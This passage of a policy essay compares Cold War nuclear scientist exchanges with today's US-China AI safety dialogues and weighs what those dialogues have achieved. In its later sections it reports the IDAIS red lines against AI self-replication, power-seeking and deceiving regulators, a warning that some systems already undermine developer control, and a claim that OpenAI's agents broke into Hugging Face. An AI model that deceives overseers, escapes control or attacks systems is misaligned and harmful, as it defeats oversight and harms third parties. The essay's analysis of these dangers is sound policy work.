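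Forecasts of Chinese intentions deserve much less trust. When an expert says that Beijing would honor a limit on AI, he may be guessing, or repeating what officials want Americans to believe. The leadership may also change its mind. The Americans can ask him for predictions with a date and an outcome that anyone can observe, such as whether a ministry will publish a certain rule by June. If events he calls 90 percent likely happen only half the time, his confidence is a poor guide. A single correct prediction could be luck, so it takes years to judge his record.

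A forecast that would embarrass Beijing, such as one that China would probably break the agreement, deserves more attention than one that repeats the official line. But even the latter can be useful to a negotiator as evidence of what Beijing wants Washington to expect.

The expert's recommendation for American law should carry no weight merely because he makes it. Suppose he says that Congress should require companies to test their models before release, and argues that such tests find serious faults and delay products by only two weeks. Americans can check both claims against the experience of companies that already run such tests. He has no special authority to judge whether the added safety is worth the delay, because that is a judgment about American interests.

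Congressional staff could rewrite the expert's proposal without his name and give it to an American who opposes new rules. If the reasons hold up against that person's objections, lawmakers can use them without relying on the expert. They can also ask whether China imposes the same requirement on its own companies. If it doesn't, the proposal could still be right for the United States, but the expert should be able to explain the difference.

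### Advisers whom a state coaches or chooses

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser decides for himself what to say. If a ministry has written his answers, the bias that matters is the ministry's, and the adviser's own honesty does little to protect the listener. The ministry's bias may be small on a pandemic and very large on censorship or chips. A listener who knows the adviser well could easily underestimate it.

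Coaching also makes it less useful to consult several people. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) calls collusion a common concern wherever advisers can discuss their intentions. A government could send one expert to sound alarmed and another to sound relaxed, having agreed with them beforehand on the position both would eventually take. Advisers with opposing biases keep each other honest only if each really gains by exposing the other, so the Americans would need to find at least one of the two experts themselves.

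A government can mislead by choosing which honest experts speak, and it can mislead more when it has more experts to choose from. Suppose ten Chinese experts honestly rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their country's AI rules work, and each is wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the Americans pick an expert at random, the rating will be correct on average, but if the government sends the expert with the highest rating, it will be too high by about 0.16 on average.

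The Americans could subtract 0.16 if they knew that the government had ten experts to choose from, or about 0.07 if it had only two. But outsiders rarely know how many people a government passed over, or why. It would be better for the Americans to choose the speakers themselves, based on published work, and to include people who hold no advisory post. Even that fails if the authorities control who may publish or travel.

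Reputation is a weaker check too. An adviser who expects to return has a reason to protect his credibility, but his government can replace him once foreigners stop believing him. The government can also keep him ignorant. A scientist who has never heard of a failed test can sincerely deny that one took place, and questioning him will not reveal the failure.

Americans can protect themselves against biased advice by consulting their own sources, but having those sources can change the advice they receive. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) found that an adviser's reports may become less informative when the listener has private information. Her model, which concerns a single biased adviser, gives no reason to go without independent evidence, but it suggests that a delegation with such evidence should not count on hearing the same advice it would have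 heard without it.

When an adviser has an interest, the most reliable claims are those that others can check. A government may decide which test results its scientists can share, but it cannot change the result when an American laboratory repeats one of the tests. It has even less control if the Americans choose which openly available Chinese model to test and ask the Chinese experts to explain the result.

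## What exchanges between rival nuclear scientists achieved

American scientists have been meeting experts from hostile governments since the 1950s, usually to discuss nuclear weapons. The Soviet and Chinese participants needed permission to travel and reported to officials, and some had designed the weapons under discussion. These meetings are the closest historical test of whether such exchanges can change policy. Participants and historians have described four of them in enough detail to trace what followed.

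### Missile defense before the 1972 treaty

The Pugwash Conferences take their name from the village in Nova Scotia where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. A smaller Soviet-American study group grew out of them. In the 1960s, participants in both discussed anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads.

At first, the Soviets wanted the two countries to limit offensive weapons and leave defenses alone, as the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told Chinese colleagues years later, according to Wang (2019) in *Controlled Exchanges*. This position was appealing because interceptors protect people. The Americans replied that a determined enemy could defeat a missile defense system and that building one would speed up the arms race. A country that wants 100 warheads to reach their targets, and expects its rival to intercept half of those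 it launches, will build 200. In 1964 the Americans proposed a treaty to limit anti-ballistic missile systems, as the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (1989) recounted in *Arms Control Physics*.

When President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary urged limits on missile defenses at a summit in 1967, Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected them. Von Hippel credited Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion program, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with helping to persuade their government. In 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted each to two small missile defense sites.

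Four months later Millionshchikov drafted a report on Pugwash for the Academy's leaders. He wrote that its participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems," and he traced six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, to Pugwash proposals. Evangelista (2023), a political scientist at Cornell, quoted the draft in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov had reason to judge Pugwash favorably because he had taken a leading part in its meetings, but he was writing for Soviet readers and had no need to impress foreigners.

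The American scientists also had access to their government. Paul Doty of Harvard led talks with Soviet scientists, and he and Panofsky informally advised Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the treaty.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to sign the ABM Treaty. The United States had decided in 1967 to build an ABM system, and the Soviet Union would have had to compete with a richer country. By 1972 the two sides' nuclear forces were also roughly equal, so neither had to accept inferiority. The physicists may have supplied the reasoning for a treaty that the American program made urgent.

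Official talks between scientists had gone less well. In 1959 Panofsky led an American delegation to Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests in space. Unlike the scientists at Pugwash, the delegates officially spoke for their governments. Whenever the two delegations disagreed, the Soviets argued that detection would be easier than the Americans thought, which suited the Soviet government because it wanted a test ban with little inspection. Panofsky concluded that the attempt to separate science from politics was "essentially a failure," although he thought the talks had helped prepare the 1963 treaty's ban on testing in space.

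### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

On July 30, 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted nuclear testing and offered to extend the halt indefinitely if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to test new warheads, and it argued that nobody could verify a moratorium. Von Hippel (2013) showed that this argument was already doubtful. In 1979, a seismic station in Norway had detected a half-kiloton chemical explosion 4,000 kilometers away in Kazakhstan, even though an earthquake in the Pacific was shaking its instruments.

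Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy, suggested to von Hippel that October that a private organization might check whether the Soviets had stopped testing. Garwin (2025), a physicist who had taken part in such talks, writes that Velikhov also advised the party's Central Committee on high-technology weapons. In May 1986 delegations from three Western organizations came to a workshop in Moscow, but only the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was free to go ahead. Within two months it had set up the first of three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk.

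Gorbachev then asked Velikhov to brief the Politburo, where many members objected to such one-sided openness. When Gorbachev wondered afterwards whether to let the project proceed, Velikhov told him that the Americans were "already here." Von Hippel heard this story from Velikhov, and it may be embellished. When von Hippel and his colleagues first visited Moscow in 1983, they did not know that Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's close advisers.

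A Soviet physicist who proposed the same stations without those connections could have waited years for an answer. The permission was also a credible signal, since a government that planned to test in secret would not have wanted American seismometers nearby. The Americans could read the instruments themselves, so they did not have to judge whether Velikhov was honest.

Stopping American testing took much longer. The House of Representatives called for a joint one-year moratorium with on-site inspections, but the administration resisted, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The last Soviet test took place in 1990 and the last American one in September 1992, shortly before President George H. W. Bush accepted a spending bill that required a moratorium. President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has never ratified it. The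 Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the seismometers were only partly responsible for these limits on testing. Their clearest effect was to weaken the claim that Moscow would never allow monitoring on Soviet soil.

Later inspections embarrassed both governments. In 1987 Velikhov invited the NRDC to bring congressmen and journalists to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The next year the Soviet government offered to dismantle it. The Pentagon had told Americans that a site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, housed lasers for missile defense. Velikhov needed two years to get permission for a visit. The most powerful laser the visitors found there produced 20 kilowatts, while the United States was testing one of about a megawatt.

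People without access to the leadership could sometimes influence Gorbachev too. In 1986 he was still refusing deep cuts in nuclear missiles unless President Ronald Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for a missile defense based partly in space. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, returned that December from almost seven years of internal exile. He argued publicly that SDI would never amount to much and that Gorbachev should therefore accept the cuts. Two weeks later the leadership endorsed that view, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. But Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists had made a similar argument in Moscow in April 1985, and Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, put it to Gorbachev in a memo in February 1987. It is impossible to say which of them persuaded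 him. In December 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate all 2,611 of their land-based intermediate-range missiles.

### Panofsky's talks with Chinese bomb designers

In the 1980s Panofsky chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. He was also advising China on a particle accelerator, which gave him friends in Beijing. In May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists there, including the chief designer of the country's hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the nuclear weapons program, stayed away, but T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, brought the two men together over lunch. By 1991 Zhu was chairing a Chinese counterpart to Panofsky's committee.

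The Chinese authorities supervised the talks closely. Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part in a meeting that October, recalled that his group reported to Zhu every night. Zhu then suggested "what questions to ask and what opinions to express."

At the meeting in May, Panofsky criticized American nuclear doctrine, while none of the Chinese directly questioned their own government's policy. One of them worried that if they accepted government money for further meetings, they would no longer be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky answered that he did not expect the two sides to be alike, and that informal talks would still be useful if each side reported them to its government.

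Panofsky later thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and to stop insisting on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for large excavations. But He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky about such explosions, said he had changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause. Garwin, who served on Panofsky's committee for decades, said the exchanges had contributed to China's signing of the test ban treaty in 1996. Both Americans were judging their own work, and Wang considered the effect on Chinese policy plausible but hard to measure while so many Chinese archives remain closed.

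Zhu also wanted to know whether a test ban was coming. In 1992, expecting one, he and his colleagues persuaded the government to speed up its nuclear tests so that China could finish developing new warheads first. They had given similar advice in 1986, before they met Panofsky, so the talks did not give them the idea. But anything they learned from Americans about the prospects for a ban would have helped them plan.

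Some results are easier to document. Zhu made arms control physics a field of study in China and had students trained in it. In 2008 the two committees published a glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese.

### The laboratories and the Cox Report

Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, began hosting Chinese colleagues in the 1970s. Hecker (2026), who directed the laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes these exchanges in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Harold Agnew, who had run the laboratory in the 1970s, was the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur and brought back rock for Los Alamos to analyze. Five Americans toured the site in 1990, three of them with ties to intelligence analysis. What such visitors learned about the rock and tunnels later helped the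 United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*.

In 1994 the State Department approved a formal exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Officials from six American agencies oversaw it and limited it to subjects such as protecting nuclear materials and verifying treaties. Hecker had wanted more freedom, including joint research in basic physics. The main project was a 1998 demonstration near Beijing, in which scientists from both countries combined sensors, alarms and accounting software to protect nuclear material from theft.

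The Chinese scientists were selective about what they shared. When Hecker visited their weapons complex in October 1994, they talked freely even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but he learned only later that they had set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, which would help monitors avoid mistaking a mine blast for a nuclear test. Two Chinese institutes declined, as Prindle (1998) reported in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. One considered the work outside its field, and the other feared that the data would reveal the power of past Chinese tests. The Soviet Union had taken a similar risk at Semipalatinsk because Gorbachev wanted a test ban enough to overrule his colleagues.

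The program ended in a dispute about spying. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China knew details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead for submarine missiles. In 1998 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, widened its investigation of missile technology transfers to include the weapons laboratories. Its 1999 report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee also alleged that China was using the scientific exchanges to obtain secrets, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

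A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah supported part of the charge. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. Scholars at Stanford went further, arguing that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions.

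The evidence against the exchange program itself was much weaker. The laboratories held their first joint workshops in 1996, a year after the CIA received the documents, so the program is very unlikely to have been the source. Earlier visits to the laboratories are harder to rule out. A rebuttal, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, maintained that the program had elaborate controls from the start. Hecker wrote that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, though he has a stake in the question as its former director.

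The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese American scientist at Los Alamos. The government never charged him with espionage but held him in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologized to him. The New York Times, which had broken the story, later admitted its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker still thought Lee's security violations were egregious.

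Jeremiah's panel had urged the government to weigh the benefits of laboratory contacts as well as the risks. But American officials discouraged the contacts, and China cut them off. When Washington tried to revive the program a few years later, a Chinese general asked for a letter saying the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial." Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, persuaded colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial." Hu told Hecker that the Cox Report had also done great harm in China, where much of the public came to believe that the country's celebrated bomb designers had succeeded by stealing.

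Americans kept working with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials. Hecker believed these improvements eventually spread to the weapons complex, but he could not be sure how far. The United States lost insight into China's weapons work when it ended the laboratory program, but this did not isolate China's weapons scientists, who continued the cooperation with Russia's that had begun in the early 1990s.

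None of these contacts prevented China's later nuclear buildup. One useful result was the export controls on sensitive technology that China set up in the 1990s, under American pressure and with American technical help. China now uses those controls to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths, as The Foreign Service Journal (2026) pointed out.

### The dispute over scientists' influence

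In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American scientists and strategists had developed the theory of arms control, brought it into their own government and then spread it to the Soviet Union. He called them an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. A seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960 fits his argument well. Its participants included Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner, who all later advised presidents.

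In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista studied how contacts between scientists and activists affected Soviet policy. He noted elsewhere that Soviet scientists' prestige gave them privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. This access helps explain how Velikhov could get a project approved so quickly. It also means a new leader could quickly make such a scientist irrelevant.

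Many observers consider the scientists' influence negligible and credit Reagan with ending the Cold War. Others think governments limit weapons when it suits them and would have done so without the scientists. Evangelista counted the balance of forces and the cost of the arms race among the causes, so he and these critics disagree mostly about how much each cause mattered. Self-interest explains the ABM Treaty better than it explains the seismic project. Saving money was a good reason for Moscow to want fewer weapons, but it did not require Gorbachev to admit American seismologists over the Politburo's objections.

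A third view is that Moscow used the meetings for propaganda. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee on internal security published a hostile analysis of Pugwash making this argument. The suspicion was reasonable, since Soviet scientists later campaigned against SDI abroad just when their government wanted to stop it. But scientists sent abroad to spread a government's message may still return with their own ideas, and the Soviet scientists gave the same advice at home. Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defenses in 1983, and a year later two of his colleagues led a study that advised against imitating SDI. A propagandist also would not have chosen to show congressmen a radar that broke a treaty.

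A common weakness of the evidence is that von Hippel, Panofsky, Garwin, Hecker and Millionshchikov all described events in which they had taken part. Evangelista also worked in Soviet archives, but found less there than one might hope, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a 1994 conversation, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Much of how these meetings worked applies to AI. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, cited Pugwash as a precedent for talks in which one side has closer ties to its government. They expected such ties to limit what Chinese participants could say but did not see this as a reason to exclude them. Zhu's group was supervised more tightly than Xue Lan or Zeng Yi are known to be, and the Americans still learned from it what concerned China's weapons scientists.

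It is less certain that a Chinese AI expert could do what Velikhov did. Evangelista asked whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders, and whether those leaders could follow the scientists' advice if the security establishment objected. He also noted that Americans and Chinese have far more contact than Americans and Soviets did, so a visiting scientist is less unusual.

Ownership is another difference. The Soviet state owned the test site at Semipalatinsk, so Gorbachev could open it. Private companies develop most of the leading AI models in the United States and China. Beijing could probably force a Chinese company to admit foreign inspectors, but an American president would find it harder to make OpenAI do so, and the company would worry about its trade secrets as well as national security.

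AI safety knowledge also has more commercial value. There was little money to be made from better ways to guard plutonium, so the American laboratories could share theirs freely once the government approved. A technique that makes an AI model more reliable may also help sell it, which adds to the risk of leaks in technical talks. The cost of the arms race gave Moscow a reason for restraint, whereas both Washington and Beijing expect AI to make their countries richer.

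Rival physicists could also rely on physical evidence. They had seen what nuclear weapons do, while AI researchers still disagree about whether people will lose control of advanced systems. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion thousands of kilometers away, and satellites can photograph missile silos. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy and hide on a drive. Large data centers and their chips are easier to find and count. A limit on computing power would therefore be closer to a missile treaty than a limit on what models can do would be, although inspectors could count every chip and still not know what the chips were computing.

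Nuclear cruise missiles at sea were hard to count because they look the same as conventional ones, and American officials objected to limits on them for this reason. In 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC arranged a demonstration on the Black Sea, in which a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from warheads on a ship up to 70 meters away. The two governments still left such missiles out of the verified limits in their 1991 arms reduction treaty, and each made only a political promise to deploy no more than 880. Nobody has yet built a comparable detector for dangerous AI models, and what followed the Black Sea test suggests that governments might not agree to use one.

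## What unofficial US-China AI dialogues have produced since 2019

The oldest of the main American-Chinese dialogues on AI began in 2019. It would be unfair to expect a treaty from any of them yet, since the ABM Treaty came fifteen years after the first Pugwash conference. It is better to judge them by their influence, which has three levels: the participants agree on a text, a government or company adopts an idea from the text in its own rules or plans, and someone behaves differently because of it, for example by delaying the release of a dangerous model. The dialogues have produced several texts and some signs of adoption, but there is very little public evidence that they have changed anyone's conduct.

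### The main dialogues

| Dialogue | Organizers | Format | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS | Track 2, private, about 40 participants | Since October 2019, with 14 rounds by February 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | The Safe AI Forum, with local partners | Private meetings of scientists that end in a signed public statement | Five meetings since October 2023 |
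| Geneva company meetings | The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization | Confidential talks between AI companies and Chinese experts | July and October 2023 |
| Asia Society dialogue | The Asia Society | Track 1.5 | Third round in August 2026 |

One of the main concerns at the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings is that AI could draw the United States and China into a war neither wants. Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), says that two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the dialogue. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two former American officials who take part, described their experience in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), where Edelman said the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other.

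Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started IDAIS, according to Tsinghua University. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants sign their statements by name. The Shanghai signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's xAI, and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

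The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had sent people to meetings in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge what came of them.

Other series get even less attention. American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024 while officials from the two countries held their first AI talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

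Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, noted in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. The West includes Europe, so the figure is not a count of American-Chinese dialogues alone. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, for example, held four China-Europe talks in 2024 and 2025, which CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes. A 2024 count listed eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI since 2022, but only two of them focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI.

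### The joint texts

Brookings and CISS published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It lists American and Chinese definitions side by side instead of requiring a shared one. Li considers the glossary's definitions of terms such as "frontier model" more precise than either government's, but offers no comparison to support this.

The best-known text is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting in March 2024. Its signatories wanted to rule out AI systems that do any of the following:

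- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, which includes building new systems at least as capable;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- have the ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
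- have the ability to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

The other four lines depend on the ban on deception, because a test is useless if the system can hide what it would do. The lines on cyberattacks and deception forbid the ability itself, so a system that has the ability violates them even if it never uses it. This is strict, but it lets a regulator test for a violation before anyone is harmed.

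The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and developers would have to show their systems were safe. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Companies and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before it crossed a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds. Once a model passed one, its developer would have to submit a "safety case," a quantitative argument that the design is safe, and a government could require independent experts to approve it before training continued.

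Each government would first use verification at home, to check that a company's test results were genuine and its safeguards were in place. Later, governments might use the same methods on each other, for example to check another country's declarations about its large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that logs what a system does, and devices built into AI chips. They wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund the research, so that no single country could control it. They called for new methods and did not claim that any existing one would work between rivals.

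The Shanghai statement of July 2025 repeated much of this more urgently. Earlier statements had described the danger as mostly in the future, but this one warned that some existing AI systems already showed a tendency to undermine their developers' control.

The London meeting in April 2026 focused more narrowly on the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other nonstate actors. The signatories predicted that within a year, even nonstate actors with minimal capacity of their own would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release. They also called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers would notice a customer trying to buy part of a dangerous pathogen.

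Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the London statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ in places. In the English version, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy is probably a mistake. A difference in the definition of "non-state actors" could matter more. The English term covers individuals, criminal groups and other nongovernmental entities, while the Chinese term covers those who act without a government's authorization. A private company that hacks on a ministry's orders would therefore seem to fit only the English definition. The US has accused China of using such contractors, so diplomats who borrowed the wording could unknowingly agree to different things.

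### From text to practice

The clearest example of adoption is a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It closely resembles the IDAIS statements and sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers that include self-replication, strategic deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The laboratory also tested 18 leading models against the framework, so these ideas affected at least its own research.

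It is less clear that the laboratory got the idea from IDAIS. Anthropic had published a safety policy based on thresholds in 2023, and the Venice signatories said they were building on such policies. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting called for early-warning thresholds. The idea may therefore have moved in both directions between Chinese laboratories and the dialogue. Concordia AI is a plausible link, since it co-wrote the framework and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. No company is publicly known to have held back a model because of the framework.

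Chinese companies have also promised to take part in international discussions of AI safety and share good practice. An industry alliance added this promise when it updated its voluntary safety commitments in July 2025, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. But Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of how they carry out the commitments fairly generic, with little detail about any one company.

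Evidence that officials are interested is weaker than it sounds. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm," according to the organizers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. But officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and neither government has since required developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. In July 2025 Hinton, Yao and others met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The meeting shows that the scientists have access, but the official account does not include which dangers they discussed.

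The red lines have also become known outside the two countries. A World Economic Forum article (2025) proposed behavioral limits and noted that IDAIS had explored a similar concept. The glossary seems to have had less success. Li pointed out that there is no procedure for passing its definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency most likely to use them.

Cyberattacks are the hardest test of whether the red lines changed conduct. The Beijing signatories wanted reliable tests in place before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross a line. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some systems could already carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks, and that some damage was now likely. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Because nobody defined "serious" losses, people can dispute whether that attack crossed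 the line, but the line did not stop companies from building systems that came close to it.

### Credit for official agreements

People credit unofficial dialogues in part with contributing to official ones. In April 2024, a month before the two governments' talks in Geneva, Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, published a Brookings commentary called "Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue." By then, Brookings and CISS had been meeting for more than four years, so their participants had many ideas to pass on.

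But Hass has since called the Geneva talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared," and said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If the unofficial dialogue was meant to prepare the official one, it did not prepare the officials who took part. It may still have helped persuade the governments to meet, though there are simpler explanations. Biden and Xi agreed on the talks in November 2023, when both wanted to steady relations after the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and a year after ChatGPT made AI a public concern.

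The 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a stronger candidate, because it concerns the kind of danger that Brookings and CISS had been discussing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* lists the agreement alongside the growth in Track 2 dialogues. The order of events is thin evidence that the dialogues led to the statement. The Pentagon had already committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to join them. Washington's own campaign is therefore enough to explain why the United States agreed. CISS may have helped persuade Beijing, but nobody has published evidence of it. There is also no sign that the statement changed how either country handles its nuclear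 weapons.

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to revive official talks, soon after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them both. The unofficial dialogues may have contributed more to the content of those talks than to the decision to hold them. For example, the Venice signatories called for AI incident reporting two years before the governments agreed on an incident channel. But rival governments have set up hotlines since the 1960s, so officials could easily have thought of the channel without the scientists' help.

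This uncertainty exists partly because Track 2 gives governments "total deniability," as Edelman noted. An official who takes an idea from a Track 2 meeting has good reason not to say where it came from. Many participants also advise their governments, so a proposal that seems to come from the experts may have started with an official. The best evidence would be a negotiator's notes or an early draft that shows where a phrase came from, but governments rarely release those during negotiations.

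### Selection, vagueness and self-assessment

Attendance at these meetings is voluntary, and organizers invite people they expect to be constructive. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, said he had found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, as Silicon UK reported, but the participants there already worried about AI. Participants also overlap between meetings. Yao signed the statements from the first three, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and also took part in Shanghai and London. Because of this overlap, the five statements are weaker evidence of consensus than they would be if they came from separate groups.

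Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found his respondents through his own contacts and referrals, and thirteen people are too few to settle anything, but the result fits the suspicion that optimists are more likely to take part in dialogue.

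Supporters can reply that the dialogues are useful even if most of the participants' colleagues disagree with them. If two prominent Chinese scientists and two prominent American ones agree on a danger, they show that it is possible to hold that view in both countries, and they give officials someone to ask about it. This is a good reason to hold the meetings, but it does not justify describing the participants' statements as the view of Chinese or American science.

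Critics also complain that the participants agree only because their words are vague. The Beijing statement forbids AI systems to increase their power "unduly" or to help weapon designers "substantially," and each government could decide what those words mean. Kimmel recalled that in 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking with the "intent" of helping their companies. The promise did not last, partly because neither trusted the other to judge intent. He also warned that Xi's calls for "secure and controllable" AI may refer to protection from foreign technology as much as from accidents.

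The later texts are somewhat more specific. A regulator could turn the London proposals on DNA screening into a rule fairly easily, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had to define self-replication before it could test for it. Yet the London signatories became more specific partly by moving to an easier subject, since both governments want to stop terrorists from using AI. The London statement only briefly mentions systems that escape human control, and fewer people in either capital agree on what to do about those.

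Much of what the public knows about the dialogues comes from people who run them, fund them or take part. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* praised the Venice meeting for reaching an especially substantive consensus, but the Berggruen Institute, which publishes the magazine, helped host the meeting. Concordia AI reported on the Shanghai statement, which its chief executive had signed, though it disclosed this. Such accounts still matter because participants are often the only witnesses, and they are sometimes frank. Hass admitted that some rounds of his own dialogue seemed to achieve nothing and that progress came in sudden jumps. A critic could answer that this description suits an organizer, because it lets a year without results pass as a normal part of a successful dialogue.

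### What Washington can learn

Former American officials also value talks as a source of information. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow reported that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chu was speaking of talks with Chinese officials, but Li makes a similar argument for unofficial talks, calling them "intelligence, not concession."

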